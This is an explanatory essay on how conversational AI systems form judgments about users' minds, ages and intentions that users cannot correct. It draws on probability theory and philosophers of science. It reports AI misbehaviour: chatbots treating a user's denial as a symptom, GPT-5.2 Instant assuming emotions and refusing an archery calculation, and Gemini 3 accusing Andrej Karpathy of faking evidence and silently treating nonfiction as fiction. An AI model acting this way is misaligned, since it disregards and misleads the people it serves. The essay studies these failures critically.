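# Self-sealing inferences about users' mental states by conversational AI

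## What conversational AI systems infer about their users

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude that answer people's messages in ordinary language. They also draw conclusions about the person writing, for example that she is upset, that he is joking, or that the account probably belongs to a fifteen-year-old. Some of these conclusions are about feelings and intentions, which people normally expect to be believed about. An inference of this kind is self-sealing when nothing the person could reply would count against it. The problem predates chatbots, as psychiatrists have argued for decades about patients who deny that they are ill, and philosophers have argued for much longer about how much authority people have on their own minds.

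In an invented example of this pattern, a man argues to a chatbot that his town should replace its traffic lights with roundabouts. He writes long messages quickly, with capital letters and many exclamation marks. The chatbot replies that he seems manic and suggests that he see a doctor. He denies being manic, saying that he slept eight hours, has designed road junctions for twenty years, and always writes this way about roundabouts. The chatbot replies that people in a manic episode typically deny it.

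That last reply may well be true of people in manic episodes, but it lets the judgment stand whether the man agrees or disagrees that he is manic. His disagreement may even have strengthened it slightly. The chatbot also ignored his eight hours of sleep, which a doctor would want to know about. Still, some people who write like this are ill and will insist that they are fine, and a chatbot that dropped every concern at the first denial would not help them. How can a system hold a judgment about someone's mind against that person's word, when it has good grounds, and still leave the person a way to show that the judgment is wrong?

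### The kinds of judgment

*Mental AI* (2026), a preprint about systems that act on inferences about people's minds, lists many possible targets for these inferences, from mood and fatigue to intention, personality and mental-health risk. It distinguishes inference from record-keeping. A music service makes an inference about a listener's mind if it concludes from her listening that she is lonely and changes what it does as a result, but not if it only stores the genre she picked. The preprint's test is to hold the input fixed and ask whether a different reading of the person's mind would have changed the response.

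With chatbots, the simplest case is a passing emotion: irritation at a bug, worry before an exam. Motives and intentions come next. OpenAI, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), explains that a request may look ordinary alone and mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, and that it trains ChatGPT to notice the difference. Mental illness is a further target, as when a chatbot looks for signs of mania or psychosis. So is dependence on the chatbot itself. Among the stored notes that Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, collected from ChatGPT accounts, one records that a user "relies heavily" on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short. (Whether that is dependence or just making do is exactly the sort of thing the user might want to argue about.)

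Age is not a mental state, but it belongs here because companies infer it from behaviour and sometimes overrule what the user has told them, and because it makes a helpful comparison. A passport settles a person's age. A clinician assessing mania can ask about sleep, history and what the family has noticed. There is often little evidence of a passing mood or an intention beyond the person's own account and what they do next. Ignoring the person's word is therefore most damaging in the judgments with the least outside evidence.

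Any of these judgments can be in the reply itself, in a separate classifier that changes how the system handles the conversation, or in background instructions and stored notes that shape the reply. Users can effectively dispute a judgment only if they can see it and their answer reaches the part of the system that holds it.

### In the visible reply

Judgments in the visible reply are the easiest to study because anyone with a transcript can count them. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) counted them in 23,400 conversations. Language models played both the user and the assistant, because researchers cannot randomly assign personalities to real people. Every simulated user started from the same description of an ordinary person, and most also received a short paragraph describing one of thirteen characteristics, such as extraversion or trust in AI. The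 researchers told the assistant to be neutral, to encourage the user's independence, or to go along with what the user wanted. Each conversation began with one of 100 scenarios and lasted at most ten exchanges.

They then labelled each message by who attributes mental states to whom. A message counts as an attribution if its writer represents themselves or the other party as feeling, wanting, thinking, planning or the like.

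| Direction | Example from the researchers' rules |
|---|---|
| User to self | "I'm feeling optimistic!" |
| Assistant to self | "I think that's smart" |
| User to assistant | "What do you think?" |
| Assistant to user | "It sounds like you have a great plan already" |

An assistant that tells a man he seems manic is making an assistant-to-user attribution. Two trained coders agreed very closely on such attributions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but on only 30 messages. A language model then applied the coding rules to a larger sample, and the researchers trained a smaller model on its labels to label the rest. The smaller model's labels matched the larger model's reasonably well for assistant-to-user attributions, but less closely than for the user's attributions to the assistant or the assistant's to itself.

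On average, 74.7 percent of the assistant's messages attributed some mental state to the user. When the simulated user was high in neuroticism (prone to worry, sensitive to criticism, often feeling low), that share was 7.7 percentage points higher than for the baseline user (95 percent interval 4.2 to 11.1), the largest rise for any of the thirteen characteristics. Attachment anxiety and social anxiety each added between five and six points. Topic made a larger difference than any of these characteristics, with the share 17.2 points higher in scenarios where the user wanted personal guidance than in scenarios of everyday use.

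The study by Yan and colleagues measures how often an assistant attributes mental states to the user. Its labelling rule is to "score the language, not whether the target actually possesses the state", and praise for a great plan counts as much as a remark about mania. Denied states also count, so "I misread you, you are not manic" would score the same as "you are manic". The 7.7 points therefore cannot show that chatbots treat anxious people as patients, and Yan and colleagues do not claim this. The simulated user was instructed to worry, so an assistant that remarks on the worry may be reading the user correctly. Studying whether an attribution is right, and whether the user could get it withdrawn, would require following a single attribution through the user's objection and into the next reply.

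The scenarios lean towards personal topics, which probably raises the 74.7 percent figure, but it is still informative because the share was 50 percent even in the scenario category with the fewest attributions. Inferring what the other person thinks and feels is a normal part of conversation. A rule against it would stop chatbots from saying "that sounds frustrating" as well as "you seem manic".

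When a system's judgment of a user appears in its visible reply, the user has the great advantage of being able to read it. The man with the roundabouts can object within seconds. His objection may not change anything, but he knows that the system has judged him.

### In a classifier

A classifier, such as an email spam filter, is a program that sorts its input into categories. A distress classifier computes a score for a message or a whole conversation. If the score passes a set threshold, the classifier "fires" and the system takes an action it otherwise would not have taken. The system can do all of this without telling the user.

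In October 2025 OpenAI described a real-time router that had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The company said it would now send some of them to a faster model instead, so that help would arrive sooner. Such routing may well be good for people in distress, but it also means that someone can pick one model and get an answer from another because of a judgment about their state of mind.

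Classifiers miss some people who have a condition and flag some who do not (false positives). Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more people who have the condition, but it also flags more people who are only excited about a subject.

Age prediction in ChatGPT shows how a false positive affects users. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. If it predicts that the user may be under 18, it can move the account into a restricted version for teenagers, even if the user gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction "is not perfect". TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* covers adults who were placed in the teenage version. The complaint there is less about the extra click than about being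 misread by a chatbot and then having to hand over more personal details to prove it wrong.

An adult whom OpenAI wrongly predicts to be a teenager can correct the judgment with a live selfie or a government ID, which an outside company called Persona checks. Telling ChatGPT his age is not enough. The check is a nuisance, and some people will have good reasons not to want to do it. OpenAI notifies the user by email and in ChatGPT when the prediction moves an adult account into the teenage version, and the user can see the age category in the settings. Once Persona has confirmed an adult's age, the restrictions come off and the predictions stop.

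A user has no equivalent of a passport to disprove a classifier's inference of distress or mania, and may never learn that the classifier flagged him. If he suspects it did and objects in the chat, the classifier may simply score his objection as more text. A crude classifier might even give "I am NOT manic" a higher score for mania because it contains capital letters and the word "manic".

### In instructions and stored memory

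A system prompt is text that the company places before the user's first message. The model reads it before every reply, and the user ordinarily does not see it, although Anthropic publishes the ones for its own chat app. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes instructions to look out for signs of mania or psychosis and to keep the conversation suitable for young people if the user seems to be a minor. A prompt like this goes to every user, so it sets what the model looks for but contains no judgment about any particular person. Anthropic also explains there that it may send the model reminders "when a classifier fires" or another condition is met. It appends one of these, meant for long conversations, to the user's message, so the model reads words the user did not write as part of the user's turn.

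Stored memory, by contrast, consists of notes about one person that the system keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. Dash and colleagues looked at 2,050 such notes from the ChatGPT accounts of people who had donated their records. For 96 percent of the notes, they found no request from the user to remember anything. Fifty-two percent had psychological content, most often a desire or a goal, less often an emotion. In one, the system recorded that the user "has been feeling lonely at times" despite having friends and family.

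Most of these notes were faithful to what users had written. A language model judged that 77 percent of them stated or closely paraphrased something in the user's history and another 14 percent could be logically inferred from it. It rated 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported, sometimes only because it lacked access to files the user had uploaded. A typical weak case is harmless, such as a note that a user likes Nirvana when they had asked for similar bands.

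The same small step matters more when the subject is health. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also found that the system created over 95 percent of memory entries without an explicit request, and they report that memory tends to condense passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. This is compatible with the finding that notes are mostly faithful, because a note can repeat "I have felt low this week" almost exactly and omit only "this week". In an example Zaman and Hoque invented, the memory keeps a cognitive symptom that the user mentioned, even though the visible reply contains no sensitive inference. A user who reads only the replies would have no reason to think anything needed correcting.

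Both studies used records of an older design, in which notes were separate entries written during the chat. In June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a new design, which it describes in *Dreaming*, where a background process draws on many conversations at once to keep an overall picture of the user up to date. Users can read a summary of that picture and type in corrections. But OpenAI says on its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply.

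Some notes fall outside these controls. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of danger that a separate model writes and that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. The company limits them to serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others and keeps them for a limited time. In its own tests they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, a decent score that still leaves room for partly wrong notes. OpenAI says that turning memory off does not turn off safety uses of this kind, and neither its announcement nor its help page mentions a way for users to read or dispute a safety summary. There is a case for the secrecy, since a person planning to hurt someone could use the note to learn what to leave out next time, but it also hides the note from a person it describes wrongly.

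These locations also feed into one another, which makes it hard for a user to know what he is answering. "You seem manic" might have come from the model's reading of the capital letters, a system prompt that told it to look for mania, a reminder triggered by a classifier, or a stored note about a bad week in March. *Mental AI* makes the general point that people often cannot tell which signals a system used or which reply a given inference caused, and that this weakens their ability to correct the inference. The man with the roundabouts can respond only to the sentence he sees. If it came from a stored note, he may persuade the chatbot this evening that he isn't manic, then get the same response next week because the note is still there.

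## What makes an inference self-sealing

A chatbot's inference about a user's mental state is self-sealing when nothing the user could do in response would lower the chatbot's confidence in it. Possible responses include denying it, giving reasons, joking, producing a sleep record, or ignoring the remark. The wording alone doesn't show whether an inference is self-sealing, because that depends on how the chatbot treats such responses. For example, "You seem manic" is correctable if hearing that the user slept eight hours would make the chatbot less sure.

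A single transcript usually can't show whether an inference is self-sealing, because it contains only the reply that the user happened to make. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, was able to compare many cases. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) retells his 1631 account of how the accusers reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, because witches try hard to look virtuous. They counted both fear and calm in prison as evidence of guilt. If she fled she was guilty, and if she stayed, the devil had held her back. Someone who followed only one case would have heard only one of these arguments, and it might have sounded sensible.

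In the witch trials every reply raised confidence, which is the most extreme form of self-sealing. A chatbot would reason this way if it took the man's "no" as a symptom and would have taken his "yes" as a confession. In a milder form no reply makes any difference: the chatbot answers politely and the judgment stays exactly where it was. The remaining form is harder to spot, because the chatbot does respond to what the person tells it. Each time he reports something that doesn't fit, it adds an assumption that makes it fit. He slept eight hours, so he must be lying about his sleep. He answers calmly, so he must be testing the chatbot. He gives good reasons, so he must be in denial. (The devil who kept the woman from fleeing was an assumption of this sort.)

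### How a reply should change confidence

Probability theory limits how a consistent reasoner can respond to replies. Suppose a system thinks there is some probability that a user has a condition, and asks him about it. To keep things simple, he can only deny it or admit it. Everyone who has the condition would do one or the other, so:

P(condition) = P(condition and denial) + P(condition and admission)

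The probability of two things together is the probability of one of them multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Hence:

P(condition) = P(denial) × P(condition given denial) + P(admission) × P(condition given admission)

The left side is the system's confidence today. The right side is the sum of the two confidences it might have tomorrow, each weighted by the chance of the reply that would lead to it. Today's confidence must therefore equal the weighted average of tomorrow's possible confidences. Yudkowsky calls this rule conservation of expected evidence, and statisticians call it the law of total expectation. With more kinds of reply, the sum has more terms.

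Some invented figures illustrate the rule. Out of 1,000 users, 100 have the condition. When asked, 80 percent of those who have it deny it, as do 95 percent of those who don't. The other 5 percent of users without the condition wrongly say they have it.

| | Deny it | Admit it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not have it | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |
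| Share who have it | 8.6% | 30.8% | 10% |

Before asking, the system should be 10 percent confident about any one of these users. A denial lowers that to about 8.6 percent, and an admission raises it to about 30.8 percent. Because denials are much more common than admissions, the average of these two figures, weighted by how often each reply occurs, is still 10 percent. The likelihood ratio of a reply is its probability if the judgment is true divided by its probability if the judgment is false. For a denial, the ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.95, or about 0.84, and a ratio below 1 lowers confidence. For an admission, the ratio is 4, which raises confidence.

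A system contradicts itself if every possible reply would raise its confidence. Suppose its confidence is 10 percent before it asks, and would rise to 12 percent after a denial and 31 percent after an admission. A consistent system's confidence before asking equals the average of its possible confidences afterward, weighted by how likely each reply is, so this system should already be at 12 percent or more. For the same reason, a reply can raise a consistent system's confidence only if another possible reply would lower it.

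The remaining kind of judgment, which no reply changes, can be consistent. It is consistent if people with and without the condition deny it equally often, because a denial then carries no information. It is also consistent if the system is completely certain, since no evidence can change a probability of 100 percent. A stored note that records "the user is manic" as fact may make the system this certain. Any objection to such a judgment has to be factual. For example, the two groups may not deny the condition equally often, or the certainty may have come from a single evening when the user was excited.

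Treating denial as a symptom can also be coherent. If the two rates are swapped, so that 95 percent of people with the condition deny it and only 80 percent of the others do, a denial raises confidence from 10 percent to 11.7 percent and an admission lowers it to 2.7 percent. A system that counts "no" as evidence of mania must therefore count "yes" as evidence against it. Occasionally that is right. If the man had replied "Ha, completely manic about roundabouts", he would be using the word loosely, and it would probably be a good sign. But a chatbot that would also have treated an earnest "yes" as confirmation is making the same mistake as the witch-hunters. Yudkowsky applies the same test to the claim that the absence of sabotage was evidence of a secret network of Japanese-American saboteurs. Anyone who believed this would have to treat actual sabotage as evidence that no network existed.

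Chatbots don't keep tables like this, and nothing forces their judgments to average out. The rule describes what consistency requires and doesn't predict how any system behaves. It also doesn't establish how often people deny a condition they have, which is an empirical question.

### Popper's complaint

The best-known attack on judgments that nothing can count against came from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who had worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler. In the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls telling Adler in 1919 about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case without difficulty, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that he supposed it was now thousand-and-one-fold.

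Popper argues that an observation supports a theory only if some other result would have counted against it, and that no human behaviour could count against Freud's theory or Adler's. He imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save a child. A Freudian can explain the drowning by repression and the rescue by sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden impulse into something admirable. An Adlerian can explain both by feelings of inferiority, since each man needed to prove that he dared. Popper concludes that the many cases analysts had counted as support showed only that each could be interpreted using the theory. He contrasts these theories with Einstein's, which implied that light from a star bends as it passes the sun. Astronomers checked this during an eclipse in 1919 and might have found no shift, which would have counted against the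 theory.

The averaging rule bears out the first premise, because if no outcome can count against a theory, none can support it. The second premise is more doubtful, and even Popper leaves room for exceptions. In a footnote he asks which responses from a patient would refute "not merely a particular analytic diagnosis but psycho-analysis itself". Whether an analyst would give up a theory is a separate question from whether he would give up a judgment about a particular patient. With chatbots, what matters is mostly whether they would give up a judgment about a particular user.

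### Freud's answer

*Constructions in Analysis* (Freud, 1937) begins with a scientist's accusation that analysts play "Heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients. If the patient agrees with an interpretation, the analyst takes it as right, and if he disagrees, the analyst calls that resistance and still takes the interpretation as right. Freud called the accusation unjust and explained how analysts really treat a patient's yes or no. His subject was the "construction", an account of part of the patient's forgotten childhood that the analyst works out and presents to him.

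Freud's defence is that a patient's "yes" or "no" is weak evidence about whether a construction is correct. He thinks a "no" usually expresses resistance or means that the construction is incomplete, and is only rarely legitimate disagreement, but he doesn't count it as evidence that the construction is correct. A "yes" has value only if new memories follow, because the patient may agree just to keep something else hidden. The analyst therefore looks for indirect signs. One of Freud's patients, denying that he found a fee too high, meant to say that ten dollars were nothing to him but said "ten shillings". If a construction is wrong, Freud writes, the patient seems untouched by it and answers neither yes nor no. If nothing further comes of it, the analyst admits the mistake at a suitable moment. Until then, the analyst treats the construction as a conjecture and doesn't argue with a patient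 who denies it.

This answer is better than its reputation suggests. The averaging rule covers every possible reaction, including indifference, so agreement and protest could both favour a construction as long as indifference counts against it. Freud says that it does, which means his method, as he describes it, isn't self-sealing.

The weakness is in how he reads the signs. He allows that a patient's indifference may only mean that the reaction is delayed, and he sets no date by which it must arrive. He also treats "I should never have thought of that" as a clear confirmation from the unconscious, although someone about whom the construction was simply false might well use the same words. The analyst decides afterwards which remarks resemble the construction closely enough to confirm it. Popper's footnote asks for the opposite procedure, in which analysts agree beforehand which observable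 reactions would count as a refutation. (Both men also discuss whether analysts put ideas into their patients' heads, which is a different problem, since there the judgment changes the evidence.)

The chatbot in the roundabouts example falls short even of Freud's standard, because it argued with the man about his denial and used the denial as support. Freud says analysts do neither.

### Whether the fault is in the theory

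Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science who criticised both Popper and Freud, thought that Freud's theory could be tested, contrary to Popper, but that Freud's case for it failed. His essay *The degeneration of Popper's theory of demarcation* quotes Popper as writing in 1974 that the theory has no potential falsifiers. Grünbaum called it "demonstrably falsifiable" in an interview with the website Simply Charly. He also thought falsifiability far too generous a standard for science, since "the moon is made of green cheese" meets it. In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), he argued that Freud's reasoning for his main hypotheses was badly flawed even if one trusts the observations, and that observations made during treatment deserve little trust anyway.

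Grünbaum's reply matters here mainly because it distinguishes a theory from the people who hold it. He argued that whether a theory can be falsified is a matter of logic, while refusing to accept evidence against it is a failing of its defenders. The same distinction applies to chatbots. Medical knowledge about mania is testable, but a chatbot can still apply it to a user in a way that he can never correct. A chatbot could also take its idea of someone's character from astrology and drop it as soon as the user says "that's not me at all".

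The philosopher Frank Cioffi thought Popper and Grünbaum both put too much weight on testability. In Butterflies and Wheels' *Was Freud a Pseudoscientist?* he points out that newspaper astrology is testable, and has failed its tests, but still isn't respectable. He also rejects Grünbaum's suggestion that Freud could test his reconstructions by seeing whether patients who accepted them got better, comparing this to testing the doctrine of the Immaculate Conception by the cures at Lourdes. He objected to Adler's reply because Adler counted his skill at explaining a case away as one more confirmation.

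Cioffi illustrates this with an anecdote about FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. Before tapping a suspect's phone, Hoover supposedly decided that the man was "subversive" if the calls were incriminating and a "cunning subversive" if they weren't. Cioffi's point is that Hoover didn't have to declare the man innocent when the calls weren't incriminating. He could have left the question open, and his mistake was to conclude that the man was guilty anyway.

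This diagnosis is right for the worst cases, but it is slightly too lenient on Hoover. If incriminating calls would have made him more suspicious, then dull calls should have made him less suspicious, at least slightly. Similarly, if a chatbot would have taken a user's admission as evidence of mania, it has to become somewhat less confident when he denies it. Only "keeping an open mind" is not enough, though the chatbot needn't conclude that he is well.

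### Saving a judgment with a new assumption

Any demand that a judgment risk refutation faces a serious objection, known as the Duhem-Quine thesis. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine observed that nobody ever tests a hypothesis alone, because predictions also depend on other assumptions, for instance about the instruments. When a prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or one of these assumptions is false, so one can keep the hypothesis after any observation by rejecting an assumption instead. A chatbot that judges a user to be manic can do the same. If the user says "I slept eight hours", this counts against mania only if the user is telling the truth and mania usually shortens sleep, and the chatbot could doubt either.

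Scientists have also saved good theories this way. The philosopher Maarten Boudry describes two cases in his doctoral thesis, *Here be Dragons* (2011). When Uranus did not move as Newton's physics implied, astronomers kept the physics and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. That planet turned out to be Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so they assumed an invisible planet called Vulcan, but they soon dropped the idea, mainly because nobody could explain why the planet should be invisible. A rule against new assumptions would have stopped astronomers from proposing Neptune as well as Vulcan.

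Boudry looks instead at how people use the assumption. In the bad cases, it could explain away any result, and its defenders bring it up only when they need it. He describes an astrologer who says that the stars at conception matter too when his forecast from a birth date fails, but never mentions conception when the forecast succeeds. A chatbot would be doing much the same if it doubted a user's honesty only when he said he was fine.

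The averaging rule shows how far confidence should fall when a hypothesis needs such an assumption. Take another 1,000 invented users, 100 of them manic. Of those 100, five slept eight hours and say so, and another 15 slept far less but also say eight. Of the 900 who aren't manic, 630 report eight hours. So 650 people report eight hours, and 20 of them, or 3.1 percent, are manic. The chatbot would be right to think that if this man is manic, he is probably wrong about his sleep, since 15 of those 20 are. But the figures already include the people who misreport, and confidence has still fallen from 10 percent to about 3. The chatbot would be making a mistake if it heard the report, reasoned that manic people misreport their sleep, and stayed at 10 percent. If the man had mentioned earlier in the conversation that he had been up since three, there would be some independent evidence for doubting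 his report, as there was for Neptune once astronomers had seen it.

In a chapter based on a paper with Johan Braeckman, Boudry sorts the ways of protecting a belief into five types. He calls them immunizing strategies when defenders bring them in from outside, and epistemic defense mechanisms when they are part of the belief system itself. The table's middle column gives examples from the thesis, and the chatbot examples are invented.

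| Type | Example in Boudry | How it might look in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the meaning of the claim | After the Second Coming failed to occur in 1873–74, Jehovah's Witnesses held that Christ had returned invisibly | "Manic" becomes "full of energy" when the man objects, and "manic" again when the chatbot recommends a doctor |
| Inferring a hidden cause only from its effects | A water diviner did not count his misses, because his powers were obviously not working at those times | The episode is severe or mild depending on whatever he last reported |
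| Treating contrary evidence as part of a plot | Freud put his critics' objections down to their own repressions | A calm reply shows how hard he is trying to seem well |
| Changing the rules of the discussion | Some alternative therapists hold that every patient is unique, so no trial can test the treatment | He is unwell, so his reasons don't need an answer |
| Adding an invisible excuse | Some parapsychologists blame failed experiments on a negative force from sceptics in the room | He must have a rare kind of mania that doesn't affect sleep |

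Boudry adds that such moves need not be deliberate, since they can follow from the way a belief is built. A chatbot may make one simply because it has learned that people in manic episodes typically deny being manic. Boudry also uses this point to answer Grünbaum, because it is often unclear where a theory ends and its defenders' excuses begin. For example, if Freud was right about repression, people should resist hearing about it.

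But that example also supports an objection to the whole approach. Some true beliefs come with built-in reasons to discount denials. Real conspirators do destroy evidence, and some people deny an obvious paralysis after a stroke. Having such a reason therefore doesn't prove a belief false. It makes denials weaker evidence for or against the belief, which then has to rest on something else. A doctor can ask the stroke patient to lift her arm, but the chatbot had only the user's capital letters and exclamation marks to go on.

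### False, stubborn, or open to another test

A self-sealing judgment may well be true. The man with the roundabouts might be manic, but the chatbot's reply would still have left him no way to correct the chatbot if he weren't. Popper made the same allowance for Freud and Adler, much of whose work he thought important and perhaps testable one day. Many false judgments are easy to correct, as when a chatbot mistakes a joke for despair but drops the idea after the user explains.

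Stubbornness is harder to tell apart from self-sealing. Suppose a system has good evidence and is 90 percent confident that someone is manic. With the denial rates from the first table, a denial lowers that only to about 88 percent. If the system recommends a doctor whenever its confidence is above 50 percent, the user will see no change and may reasonably feel that nobody is listening. But other evidence could still change the judgment. A reliable sleep record that was ten times as likely to come from a well person as from a manic one would lower the system's confidence from 90 percent to 47 percent, and it would stop recommending a doctor. The user could find out which kind of judgment he is facing by asking what evidence would change it, and then seeing whether that evidence does.

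Changing a judgment doesn't prove that it was open to correction. When Freud's defenders noted that he had revised his theories, Cioffi replied that the question is whether new observations prompted the revisions. Similarly, a chatbot that stops mentioning mania only because the topic has changed hasn't accepted a correction.

Age estimation is a different case, because the system gives little weight to the user's word but accepts another kind of proof. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT on 20 January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). In August it started to place every user it identified as under 18 in a version called ChatGPT for Teens (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the user's stated age as one signal among several, and the others can outweigh it. It is sensible to give the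 stated age little weight, because many fifteen-year-olds who want the adult version give an adult date of birth, just as almost every adult does.

An adult misjudged as a minor can still overturn the prediction through Persona's selfie or identity check. The selfie may only produce another estimate, since OpenAI receives either a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona. A passport is much better evidence of age than a selfie. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, a seventeen-year-old whose account has moved to the adult version too soon can select "I'm under 18", which starts the same age check rather than simply taking the user's word.

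If the age check counts as a reply, the judgment isn't self-sealing for most people, because they can use the check to overturn it. OpenAI says on its help page that adults can verify their age at any time if a new prediction has moved their account out of the adult version, but that the option may not be available in other situations. The check also requires a camera or an accepted document. Someone with neither can object by writing to OpenAI's privacy address, or wait for the prediction to change. For that person the estimate is close to self-sealing, though someone with a passport could overturn the same estimate in an afternoon.

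## Recorded cases in chatbots, and the opposite failure

Three well-known cases from 2025 and 2026 involve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only one case record shows a chatbot explaining away everything the user offered as proof, in a dispute about what year it was. There is much more evidence of the opposite failure, in which a chatbot goes along with a delusion or misses a crisis, and some of it concerns people who came to serious harm.

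### GPT-5.2 Instant's reassurance

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, concedes that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could come across as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It says the new version will cut back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

In OpenAI's own example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant first assures them that they are not broken. After some explanations about the city, such as long working hours and a surplus of men, it suggests that they may keep attracting the same emotionally unavailable kind of person, and adds that this wouldn't make them unlovable. The user didn't say they felt broken or unlovable, and may only have been curious about dating in the city. Such reassurance is awkward to dispute, because "I never thought I was broken" sounds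 a little like what someone who did think so would say.

OpenAI prints GPT-5.3 Instant's answer beside it as an improvement, because the new answer leaves out that opening. But the new answer also says the user tends to want authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth, judging by how they talk about relationships. It adds that they are moving to New York soon. None of this is in the printed question. The model may have drawn on stored memory or earlier conversations, or made it up, and OpenAI doesn't explain which.

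Both printed conversations end before the user replies, so they show unwarranted assumptions but not whether those assumptions were self-sealing. Either model might have dropped its guess as soon as the user disagreed.

Another example in the announcement comes a little closer to self-sealing. A user asks for help with trajectory calculations for a very long-distance archery scenario. GPT-5.2 Instant declines to help with hitting a real target, explains the general physics, and asks whether the request is for a game, a story, learning physics or real archery. It adds that it can proceed with a safe version either way. If so, no answer would get the user the full calculation, which resembles the mild form of self-sealing in which no reply makes a difference. But the refusal may come from a fixed rule about weapons, which would require no judgment about the user's intentions.

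### Claude's long conversation reminder

In 2025 Anthropic began inserting a block of instructions, known to users as the long conversation reminder, into long conversations with Claude. Much of it concerned style, such as avoiding opening praise, using few emojis and criticizing weak theories honestly. Anthropic also instructed Claude to look for signs that someone "may unknowingly be experiencing mental health symptoms" such as mania, psychosis or dissociation. If it saw them, Claude was to avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs and state its concerns openly, and it could suggest talking to a professional or a trusted friend. It was also to watch for growing detachment from reality in conversations that had begun harmlessly.

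Users could read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning, and some of them hated it. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald calls the reminder a catastrophic failure of design. He quotes an anonymous user whose long conversations with Claude all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. He also writes that people began to doubt their own perceptions after reading an instruction for Claude to check them for symptoms.

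Fitzgerald's article is weak evidence because it is an opinion piece that relies on unnamed users, has no count of cases, and includes no transcript of Claude telling a user he seems ill and then responding to his denial. The wording of the reminder is better evidence, but only of what Anthropic asked the model to look for. It contains no instruction to disregard a denial and no guidance on what should change Claude's mind.

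The word "unknowingly" could still mislead a model about what a denial means. Of the earlier 1,000 invented users, 100 had the condition, and 80 of those denied it. Suppose only those 80 don't know they are ill. Before anyone asks, the chance that a given user is unknowingly ill is 8 percent. Among the 935 users who deny being ill, it is 8.6 percent. A denial raises this chance slightly because an admission would rule out unknowing illness. But it also lowers the chance that the user is ill at all, from 10 percent to 8.6 percent. A model checking for unknowing illness could easily mistake the small rise for evidence that the user is more likely to be ill.

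Fitzgerald also reports that the reminder appeared several times while he was writing his article, once just after a discussion of the harm it did. A user's objection doesn't change the reminder, just as it doesn't change a stored note, so the man with the roundabouts may have to win the same argument repeatedly. But Claude can still read what he said earlier, so the judgment isn't self-sealing.

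Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to move such safety measures to where users can't see them. That would spare users an unpleasant discovery, but it would also keep them from learning about measures they might object to.

### Gemini 3 and the date

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model insisted that it was still 2024, because its training data went no further. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account that the model then accused him of producing the evidence with generative AI and pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as "dead giveaways".

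Gemini's judgment about Karpathy's intentions protected its judgment about the date. This is self-sealing by added assumptions, since the model assumed he had faked any evidence that didn't fit. A more convincing screenshot wouldn't have helped him, because Gemini would have treated that as fake too.

Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised, although it had earlier rejected his screenshots of search results. As with the age check in ChatGPT, the user's own statements did little to correct the error, but another method worked. A user who didn't know about the search setting would not have had that option.

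Some suspicion was reasonable, because people do send chatbots forged documents and a model without search can't check them. The larger mistake was in the starting point. A company finishes training a model before it releases it, so every public conversation takes place after the training data end, often many months after. Gemini should have guessed that it was later than 2024 before it saw a single screenshot. (Karpathy thought he might have been given an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt, which could have made matters worse.)

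The same disbelief occurred in reasoning that users would not normally see. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her work, and the system prompt gave the correct date. In its reasoning, which Google shows in summary, the model treated that date as imaginary and her nonfiction as fiction. It then returned its edits without mentioning this. Another user reported that Gemini sometimes doubted web search results too, so searching, which had settled Karpathy's dispute, didn't always correct the model.

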